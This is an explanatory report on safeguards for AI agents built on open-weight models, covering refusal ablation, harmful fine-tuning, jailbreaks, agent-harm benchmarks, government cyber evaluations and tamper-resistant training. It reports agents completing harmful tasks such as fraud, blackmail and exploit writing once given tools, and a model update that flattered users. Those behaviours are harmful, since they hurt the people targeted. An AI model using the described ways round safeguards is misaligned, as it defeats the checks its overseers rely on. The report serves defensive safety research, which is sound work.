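# Preventing misuse of AI agents built on open-weight models

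## Which safeguards can a user remove after downloading an agent's model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. The weights are billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful output, and they hold everything the model has learned. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all published the weights of language models. People often call such models open source, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the narrower term "open-weight" because most developers don't release the training code and data. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, since someone who has the weights and a large enough computer needs nothing else from the developer.

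That independence is why many people want open weights. A company can keep sensitive data on its own machines, and a small team can adapt a model to a language that the big developers neglect. But it also lets anyone remove the safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement on what safety researchers should work on, describes the misuse of open-weight models as a concern that countries share, because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release.

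### How software turns a model into an agent

A language model on its own only generates text. To make it an agent, a developer wraps it in a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and permissions and carries out its actions. The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model outputs text that specifies a tool and what to do with it, such as open a web page, run code or send a message. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

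A safeguard can be in the model's weights or outside them. The main one in the weights is refusal, the trained tendency to decline harmful requests. Developers add it by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Safeguards that operate outside the weights while the model runs are called runtime controls. One example is a classifier that screens requests. Another is a system prompt, the standing instructions that the scaffold places before the user's input.

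Tampering means changing a model's weights, or the intermediate values it computes from them, to alter its behaviour. Harmful fine-tuning trains the model further, either to weaken its refusals or to teach it a dangerous ability. Refusal ablation suppresses refusals by editing the model directly, without further training.

### One request on the developer's servers

Suppose a user asks an agent to email several thousand bank customers in the bank's name and collect the passwords they send back. If the agent is hosted, meaning it runs on its developer's servers, the safeguards start before the user types anything. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), which describes how the company polices its Claude models, mentions defences against fraudulent sign-ups. A developer can also restrict some accounts more than others. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before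 the release of GPT-6 Astra, the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

An input classifier, which is a separate AI system, then checks the request for signs of misuse. If one of Anthropic's classifiers flags possible spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the model from answering. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of blocking them, and notified the user.

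If the classifier lets the request through, the model receives it below the system prompt and may refuse. Refusal rates vary widely. The *Operator System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked through a web browser, refused 97% of harmful tasks in an internal test. Rates can be much lower against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round safeguards. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI measured a refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

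Even if the model doesn't refuse a request, the agent may have to ask permission before taking some actions. Operator was meant to check with the user before it completed a purchase or sent an email, and in a test of 607 tasks it did so in 92% of the cases that called for it. On some sites, including email services, it paused whenever the user went idle or left the page. OpenAI also blocked it from certain websites. OpenAI designed confirmation to catch the model's own mistakes, so it does little to prevent the bank fraud, where the person who would have to object is the fraudster.

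An output classifier screens what the model writes, and monitoring looks for misuse that the individual checks miss, such as several thousand emails that may each look harmless. Anthropic therefore summarises individual interactions and studies the summaries for patterns across an account. With Fable 5, it also began to keep all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that spread over many requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes another kind of monitor, which watches for unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI runs it on all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which takes significant computing power. As a last step, the host can warn the user or close the account.

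None of these layers is fully secure. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Where hosts sell fine-tuning as a service, customers can also use it to override guardrails without seeing the weights. Still, the fraudster has to get past all the layers together, and failed attempts leave traces that the company can use to change its defences. Anthropic, for example, expects to adjust the boundaries of Fable 5's classifiers as it learns from real use.

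### The same request on a downloaded copy

If the fraudster downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private machine, there is no account to check or close. The fraudster writes the system prompt, and classifiers screen requests and outputs only if the fraudster installs them. Any confirmation prompts the scaffold offers appear on the fraudster's own screen. The developer can't monitor use because it receives no traffic. Of the eight safeguards on the hosted route (account checks, input classifier, system prompt, refusal, confirmation, output classifier, monitoring and the ban), only refusal remains by default.

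*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concludes that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. This is slightly too strong, because the framework also ranks data filtering, which keeps dangerous material out of the training data, among the most durable defences. The resulting gaps in a model's knowledge are part of the weights a user downloads, just as its trained refusals are.

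Downloading a model's weights can leave behind safeguards that run separately from the model, such as classifiers. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, neither of which can be downloaded, share one underlying model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with classifiers in place, and gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In the company's tests, which did not include attempts at evasion, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. Mythos 5 had, by Anthropic's account, the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model at the time. If Anthropic had published the weights, anyone who downloaded them would have received something much closer to Mythos 5 than to Fable 5.

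The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* sorts defences into those built into the model, those in the software around it, and procedures such as audits and identity checks. The table below sorts these defences by what a user must do to get around them.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What removing it takes | Can the developer restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
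| **Simply not run** | | | |
| Account checks and bans | The developer's sign-up systems | Nothing: running a copy needs no account | No |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate models beside the main one | Leaving them out, or switching them off if they came with the weights | No. It can publish better ones, which users may ignore |
| System prompt | Text that the scaffold supplies | Writing a different one | No |
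| Confirmation screens, blocked websites, limits on what the agent can reach | The scaffold | Changing the scaffold or choosing another | Only in new versions of its own software, for users who install them |
| Monitoring and stored logs | The developer's servers | Nothing: no traffic arrives there | No |
| **Trained or edited out of the weights** | | | |
| Refusal | The weights | Tampering, or downloading a copy that someone else has tampered with | Only in a later model |
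| A trained habit of asking before acting | The weights | Tampering, or a scaffold that gives the approval itself | Only in a later model |
| Missing dangerous knowledge | The weights, as a gap | Teaching the model the material, or supplying it while the agent works | No, once someone has filled the gap |
| **In the hands of third parties** | | | |
| Rules on listing and downloading | Model hubs such as Hugging Face | Finding a copy elsewhere | No. The hub decides |
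| Identity checks and usage monitoring | Companies that run the model for customers | Using one's own hardware or a laxer host | No. The host decides |
| Checks where the harm would occur, such as the screening of DNA orders or extra login steps | The businesses and systems the agent deals with | Defeating each check separately | Not its to restore, and the download leaves it in place |

Some safeguards fall into more than one of these groups. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more when an account looks risky, but somebody has to assess the account. A downloaded model of that design would keep this ability but lose the assessment that triggers it. Classifiers that a developer publishes alongside the weights are another mixed case. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools very valuable to release and trivial to disable.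 They help users who want the protection but don't stop users who want to remove it.

Only the safeguards in the table's middle group require a user to modify the model to remove them, and this often takes little work. In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute judged that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes could be enough to undo the existing methods for making models resist tampering. Researchers are trying to make these safeguards harder to remove.

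### Why a developer cannot recall a model

The entries in the last column reflect the fact that a developer cannot change or withdraw a copy on someone else's disk. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. The developer of a hosted model can also suspend access entirely, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before later restoring both.

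The closest thing to recalling an open-weight model is delisting it, which means a hub stops offering it for download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a motivated one can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute also says that halting downloads slows a model's spread, and adds that a developer can make a bad model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. A replacement won't deter users who prefer the old model for its flaws.

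Users can also decline to install patches on a model they have downloaded. When researchers discover a jailbreak in a hosted model, the host can block it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it, and the jailbreak will keep working on the old copies. Closed models would have the same problem if their weights leaked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but it warns that stolen weights would bring similar dangers, possibly with none of the mitigations.

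### What "survives" means for different users

Whether a downloaded model keeps its safeguards depends on who downloads it. Tse and colleagues distinguish users by skill and resources, from ordinary people who modify nothing to organisations with a model developer's resources. Considering intention as well as skill gives four relevant types of user: careful deployers, careless deployers, abusers with little skill, and skilled abusers with funding.

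A careful deployer might be a firm that builds a customer-service agent and wants it to behave well. This firm can keep almost all the safeguards in the first group of the table because it chooses to run them. Its protection depends on whether good classifiers and confirmation steps exist, whether they work, and whether it can afford them, since filters need their own computing power. Careful users also remove safeguards, sometimes for good reasons. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI agents after the guardrails on closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack.

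The careless deployer means no harm either, but installs the model, perhaps fine-tunes it on company documents, and never tests the result. For this user, a safeguard survives only if it stays on without anyone maintaining it. Even refusal may not last, since Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can erode it. The deployer may also leave updates uninstalled for years. The person who eventually misuses the agent could well be one of the deployer's customers, who finds that it has tools and few restraints. Default settings in the scaffold matter more for this deployer than for anyone else on the list.

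Abusers with little skill cannot remove a model's safeguards themselves, but one capable team can remove them and publish a copy that anyone can download. Refusal therefore protects against unskilled abusers only until someone publishes a copy without it. CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a common label for versions with refusal removed. That figure counts search results, so it does not show how many distinct models there are or how capable they are as agents.

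The largest open-weight models have some protection from misuse because they take substantial computing power and expertise to run. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of frontier models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. This seems to conflict with their warning that ordinary users can directly run copies with the safeguards removed, unless the warning applies mainly to smaller models. An unskilled abuser would need a company to run such a copy of a very large model, and that company can check who its customers are.

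No safeguard in a model's weights is certain to survive a skilled and well-funded abuser. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make the work onerous. Such an abuser can also teach a model what its developer left out, and can rent or buy the machines to run it. Whether a safeguard survives therefore depends on how much money and work defeating it takes, without ruining the model, compared with getting the same ability another way.

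## Does a model without refusals make a willing and capable agent?

Removing a model's refusals adds to the danger only if they were stopping the agent from doing something it could otherwise do. Sometimes they weren't, either because the agent was already willing or because it lacks the skill and fails when it tries. Willingness and ability should therefore be measured separately. A common score, the share of harmful tasks an agent completes, combines the two, so a low score can come from either a cautious model or an incompetent one.

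### Refusing in chat, then acting anyway

Developers have mostly trained and tested refusal on conversations, where the harm would lie in what the model writes. An agent can also do harm by calling a tool, without writing anything objectionable. Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) made an early comparison of refusal in chat and in agents in *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 28 harmful tasks, such as bribing a senator, blackmailing someone for cryptocurrency and finding a password in another person's files. When asked in chat to help with these tasks, the model refused all 28. When given tools, including web search, a simulated mailbox and a simulated cryptocurrency wallet, it completed 18, refused 7 and failed at the other 3. Both tests used the same permissive system prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain the difference.

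The researchers then applied refusal ablation. The tampered agent refused nothing, completed 26 tasks, up from 18 for the original model, and failed at 2. On 24 harmless tasks, the score fell from 21 to 19, too small a change to show that the tampering had damaged the model.

The test was small and rather lenient, and it used Llama 3.1, which is now an old model. Some of the tasks were mild, such as writing an insulting email, and some were judged successful only from the agent's own report. The senator's replies were scripted and always expressed interest. The experiment is decent evidence that the model would try such tasks, but weak evidence that it would succeed against real people.

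*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap with tighter controls. The researchers wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools available, and tools plus wording that pressed the model to comply. They used fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it requested protected health data or left out a required approval. They then counted how many of the requests a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools but no added pressure. This count excludes requests the model accepted in chat, so a model that rarely refuses there can't distort it.

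The share was 52% for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, 29% for Mistral 7B, 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, 13% for Google's Gemma 3 27B and 10% for Cohere's Command R 7B. Command R's low share is partly explained by its lower use of tools in general. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on just 40% of harmless requests, against 83% for Llama.

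Replacing a neutral system prompt with one containing safety reminders reduced the gap between refusals in chat and unsafe calls from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 25% to 3% for Gemma. Qwen3-14B still made unsafe calls on 39% of the requests it had refused in chat.

Tools can weaken refusal even when the tools are harmless. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models harmful questions about pictures, with and without tools such as zooming and text recognition. All 11 refused less often with the tools. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi-K2.6 failed to refuse 30.6% of the time without tools and 41.0% with them. The average failure rate rose from 40.7% to 47.7% for the open-weight models and from 22.1% to 26.3% for the proprietary ones.

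A scaffold can make a model refuse less often without any change to its weights. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific misuse, tested DeepSeek-R1 on its own and inside two open-source research scaffolds. The model rejected 53.7% of the requests on its own, 25.8% in one scaffold and 12.1% in the other.

#### Why refusal carries over poorly

As a partial explanation, Takehi and colleagues suspect that the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Among requests that a model refused without tools, failures became more frequent with each additional tool call. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average. The content of the tool results seems to matter little, since a fake zoom that returned the unchanged picture produced almost the same failure rate as a real one (34.2% against 34.0%).

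Gupta and colleagues identified a pattern in each model's intermediate values that separates harmful from harmless requests and is associated with refusal. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker when tools were available, and in all five, a weaker pattern predicted an unsafe call fairly well. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by making the model call no tool at all. The weaker pattern therefore partly explains the unsafe calls, but something still unidentified also influences which action the model picks.

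A chat test overstates how much protection an abuser has to remove, because some of it is already gone once the model has tools.

### What AgentHarm measures

The best-known test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks is *AgentHarm*, which Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) built with the UK AI Security Institute. It has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and variations bring the total to 440. Each task is openly malicious and needs between two and eight tools. In one, the agent must find someone who makes fake passports and email them an order. The tools are imitations that return prepared results, so the agent's actions have no effect outside the test.

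AgentHarm reports a refusal rate and a harm score. A language model reads the agent's messages to determine the refusal rate. The harm score comes mostly from handwritten checks, such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and emailed the right address, with partial credit for partial success. Each harmful task is paired with a harmless one on the same topic to measure how well the agent does when it has no reason to refuse.

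The harm score combines willingness and ability. It is roughly the share of tasks the model doesn't refuse, multiplied by its score on those tasks. Mistral Large 2 refused 1% of the tasks and scored 83% on the rest, for a harm score of 82%. Llama 3.1 70B refused 70% and scored 46% on the rest, for a harm score of 14%. Removing every refusal from the Mistral model would have barely changed its harm score. Removing them from the Llama model might have roughly tripled its score, to about the 44% it reached on the harmless versions of the tasks, but its difficulty using tools would have kept it from going much higher. The researchers noticed during development that Llama 3.1 models often struggled to write tool calls in the required format.

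Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that bypassing an agent's refusals does not necessarily make it less capable. Under a jailbreak, the closed model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse, compared with 82.0% on harmless tasks without the jailbreak. This matters because some jailbreaks get a model to comply but make its responses less coherent.

The scores depend heavily on the set-up, however. Llama 3.1 70B refused 70% of the tasks in AgentHarm but only 7 of 28 in the test by Lermen and colleagues, who used different tasks and a more permissive system prompt. Scores also depend on when in a session the harmful request comes. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports AgentHarm safety rates for seven open-weight models at the start of a session and after warm-ups of different lengths. At the start, rates ranged from 27% for a 70-billion-parameter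 Llama to 76% for Gemma 4 26B. After the longest warm-up, of depth 20, these rose to 74% and 88%. This is consistent with the finding that refusal weakens as tool calls accumulate, because those calls came after the harmful request, whereas the warm-up came before it.

#### The newest open-weight models

The most recent comparison is in *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), a technical report on an open model family of the same name. The developers ran four open-weight models on 311 tasks from five benchmarks, including AgentHarm, using the same scaffold in sealed test environments. Another model judged most of the results. The table gives the figures for the 194 tasks in which the user asked directly for something malicious and for 57 harmless tasks.

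| Model | Refused outright | Gave no usable help | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 71.6% | 77.3% | 77.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.6% | 74.7% | 89.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.8% | 65.5% | 86.0% |
| K2-Horizon | 58.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |

These models refuse far more than Mistral Large 2 did in 2024, yet each gave usable help on between a quarter and a third of the malicious tasks without any tampering or jailbreak. K2-Horizon scored 97.6% for refusing plainly harmful requests in chat, but 58.2% on the agent tasks. Because the chat and agent tasks differ, the drop doesn't cleanly measure the effect of giving a model tools, but it is in the same direction as the matched comparisons.

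Refusal rates varied widely by type of task, which the averages don't show. K2-Horizon refused 84.3% of requests for general malicious use, the group that contains the AgentHarm tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well. K2-Horizon refused only 23.1% of requests to execute malicious code, and all the other models did about as badly. The developers conclude that the model recognises risk when a request uses explicit attack vocabulary but misses it when the harm lies in the action itself. Results on malicious file-system tasks show that this weakness isn't inevitable, since GLM-5.2 refused 85% of them while K2-Horizon refused 30%.

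The models also often failed to refuse when the harmful purpose emerged gradually. None of the four refused more than half of the 20 tasks that escalated over several messages. The developers warn against using these tasks to rank the models, because the results differed little between them.

### Harmless training can weaken refusal too

Most people who adapt an open-weight model want it to do a job better, and they usually fine-tune it on examples of the job done well. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested whether this affects safety. They trained three small open-weight models on ordinary, harmless demonstrations of web browsing and coding, then gave the resulting agents harmful tasks.

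After the training, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate on harmless web tasks rose from 2% to 22%. Its completion rate on harmful web tasks rose from 24% to 62%, while its refusal rate fell from 32% to 8%. In coding, all three models refused less and did more harm. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two closed models that the researchers fine-tuned through the developers' services, changed in the same direction.

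Lost refusals don't explain all of this increase. On the web tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 3% to 13% after training, yet the share of harmful tasks it completed also rose, from 14% to 57%. This was mainly because it had learned to operate a website, a skill that serves harmful and harmless purposes alike. The Llama result probably reflects both fewer refusals and greater skill, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

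The weakness seems to lie partly in the first few words of a response. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on the harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". Fine-tuning on demonstrations made the model much more likely to open by starting the task. Adding a short, automatically chosen phrase to the start of each response restored much of the refusal. That may suit a company that wants a safe agent, but because the phrase is added at runtime, an abuser can leave it out.

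#### When safety training lasts

A later experiment appears to show the reverse. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open-weight models first to be safe and then to be helpful. On average, 84% of the safety gain survived the second round of training. The experiment used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent and another simulates its tools.

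Plaut's 84% persistence figure comes from comparing three versions of each model: one trained only for safety, one trained only for helpfulness, and one trained for safety and then helpfulness. Persistence would be zero if the third version were as unsafe as the second, and 100% if it were as safe as the first. The figure therefore measures how much of an added safety gain remained, and doesn't cover the refusal training that the developers had done before release.

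Both results can hold, mainly because they concern different kinds of safety. Hahm and colleagues counted an agent as safe when it declined a harmful request. ToolEmu consists mostly of legitimate requests that an agent could carry out carelessly. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes medicine without saying how much larger, and a safe agent asks for the amount instead of guessing. Refusal isn't the goal in these tasks, and in some, such as dispatching a fire crew, it would do harm. Checking first is compatible with being helpful, so later training for helpfulness may not erase that habit, whereas refusal conflicts more directly with completing tasks.

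The models also differed in how safely they behaved at the start. Llama 3.1 8B refused about a third of the harmful web tasks before its fine-tuning. All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tried on ToolEmu scored poorly before any extra training and tended to act at the first opportunity, so Plaut had to train them to be safer before testing whether the safety lasted. The training methods differed too. Hahm and colleagues had their models imitate successful demonstrations, while Plaut's models learned from pairs of better and worse attempts.

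Plaut has not ruled out a simpler explanation, that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much. The study covers one benchmark, one training method and four models well behind the leading ones. Still, it offers some hope that a careless deployer's agent might keep a trained habit of caution through later adjustments. It offers much less hope of stopping abusers, who can train the habit away or approve each step.

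### What Kimi K3 could do

The clearest government test of a recent open-weight agent's ability is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published it a week after Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. They tested a hosted version because the weights were not yet out. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

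The first test was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a website's code. The agent receives a known vulnerability and has to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for stages along the way, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports average scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 (the strongest open-weight model a month earlier), and 76.2% for the leading US models. Kimi K3 did not reach code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20.

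In the second test, called The Last Ones, the agent attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. Every agent starts with access to the network and has a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading US models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

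A success rate of one in ten can still be dangerous, because an attacker who isn't worried about being noticed can try again. The institutes conclude from this result that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone directs it and gets it in. The simulation is easier to attack than a real network because nobody defends it, noisy actions carry no penalty, and its designers made sure that a path to the end exists.

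According to UK AISI and CAISI, the safeguards on the unmodified Kimi K3 didn't prevent the model from attempting either exploit development or the network attack. Yet the same model refused about 70% of direct malicious requests in the comparison by *K2-Horizon*. Both findings make sense if the model mainly refuses requests that openly state bad intent. Legitimate security researchers also write exploits for known flaws, and a request for one need not contain anything that a model would recognise as criminal.

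The US models were tested with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the scores compare what the models can do, not how much help a member of the public could get from them. The available help matters more to an abuser. Someone who can't get past classifiers like those on Fable 5 may get more help from Kimi K3 than from a hosted model that is much better at hacking.

The Decoder suggests that training data explains why Kimi K3 does so much worse at exploits than at general tasks. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of exploit work. If this is right, runtime controls on a closed model can limit what an open-weight model learns. The explanation is still a guess, because the test scores would also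 fit if Moonshot had put less effort into security skills.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Developers keep releasing stronger open-weight models, so any limit on ability is likely to be temporary. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The calculation uses general benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

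An average like this hides large differences between tasks. One test in *K2-Horizon* asks models to find errors in mathematical papers. On that test, the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored within three points of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but 26 points below GPT-6 Astra.

In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). A few months earlier, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025. AISI compared each open-weight model's release date with that of a closed model that performed about as well. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February. On the longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5,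 released in November 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag could be slightly shorter.

The difference between the two estimates is small enough that it could come from their methods, so it isn't good evidence that the gap is widening again. A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much worse the trailing model is. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautioned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. A model a few months behind such a jump can produce no working exploits where the leading model produces 20.

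Defenders can use the best closed models before comparable abilities become available without the same safeguards, and AISI describes this delay as time to prepare. Refusals do little to extend the delay, since safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, mainly when asked to reverse-engineer software, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals.

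Price does little to extend it either. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised rates, one full run of the simulated network attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models, but low prices make many attempts practical.

### Which part of the risk was refusal holding back?

Refusals prevent the most misuse when a request is openly malicious and the task is easy. In the bank fraud example, a current open-weight agent can easily write a convincing email and send it to a list of customers, but a plainly worded request to do so is the kind these models refuse most reliably. Kimi K3 refused about 70% of direct malicious requests and completed about 90% of harmless tasks in the same environments, so it could probably have done much of what it refused. Tampering with a model to remove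 its refusals, or downloading a copy someone else has tampered with, makes this misuse possible. People who couldn't have written the emails or the software themselves gain the most.

Even before they are removed, refusals prevent less misuse of agents than chat tests imply. The newest open-weight models already give usable help on a quarter to a third of direct malicious tasks when they have tools, and some scaffolds weaken refusal by accident.

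Kimi K3 attempted the offensive hacking tasks that evaluators gave it, and where it failed, it lacked the skill. Removing its refusals would hardly have changed those results. The same is probably true of other tasks that look like ordinary technical work unless one knows who is asking. For these tasks, the protection comes from the model's limited skill, which will not last long if open-weight models stay about half a year behind in cybersecurity.

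## Can training make refusal hard to remove?

Ordinary refusal training doesn't prepare a model's weights for further training by someone else, which helps explain why fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can undo it. Researchers have therefore tried to account for later tampering when they train the model. Some of their methods aim to make harmful fine-tuning fail. Others allow it but make it damage the model's capabilities, so that the abuser ends up with an agent that complies but can't do much.

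Both approaches rely on two ideas from ordinary training, the loss and its gradient. The loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on a set of examples. The gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights in many small steps against the gradient. Harmful fine-tuning works the same way, with harmful answers as the examples to imitate.

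### TAR: rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put the attack inside the training loop. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model that already refuses. In each round it fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 64 steps, as an abuser might, and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would do less harm next time. The quantity it minimises is

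$$\lambda_{TR}\;\mathbb{E}_{attack\sim A_{train}}\big[L_{TR}(attack(\theta);\,D_{TR})\big]\;+\;\lambda_{retain}\,L_{retain}(\theta;\,D_{retain})$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. TAR draws each attack at random from a set, A_train, and 𝔼 is the average over those draws. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which TAR computes on a dataset of harmful requests, D_TR. For refusal, this loss falls when the attacked model is more likely to give a refusal than a harmful answer. The two λ values set how much each half of the formula counts.

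The second half protects ordinary ability:

$$L_{retain}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{retain}}\big[L_{LM}(\theta,x)+\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

Here x is a piece of harmless text from the dataset D_retain, and L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next word. The intermediate values the model computes as it reads x are h_θ(x), and the weights before TAR began are θ_G0. The last term is the squared distance between the new and old intermediate values, so it penalises the model for processing harmless text differently from before.

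Calculating the exact gradient would require tracing how each original weight affects the outcome of the whole simulated attack, which takes too much compute. TAR instead computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the attack moved every starting point by the same amount.

How well TAR works depends heavily on the choice of L_TR. For a version of TAR that suppresses dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible. The loss exploded in the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the attacker then recovered. They got much better results by training the model's next-word predictions to be as uncertain as possible, which eventually held the attacker back for the whole run.

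TAR made refusal only slightly harder to remove. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded against the TAR version of Llama 3 8B 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary version. TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3. It looked far stronger when used to restrict knowledge. After 26 attacks, that version answered an average of 35.2% of biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for the unprotected model and 25% for guessing.

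That stronger result has not held up well. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained a TAR model on the suppressed biology. Its accuracy returned to above 60% within about 130 steps in all but the mildest of five attacks. Most of the other methods they tested failed sooner, so TAR did make retraining somewhat harder.

### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

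Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, accept that an abuser can always train the model further. Their method, SEAM, tries to arrange the weights so that each step towards harmful behaviour is also a step away from competence. It minimises the sum of three losses:

$$L(\theta)=L_{ul}(\theta)+\alpha\,L_{up}(\theta)+\beta\,L_{sd}(\theta)$$

The self-destructive loss, L_sd, sets the trap:

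$$L_{sd}(\theta)=\mathrm{sim}\big(g_a(\theta),\,g_b(\theta)\big)$$

Here g_a is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, the gradient an abuser would follow, and g_b is the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. Sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Minimising it therefore pushes g_a and g_b towards opposite directions.

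The other two terms are

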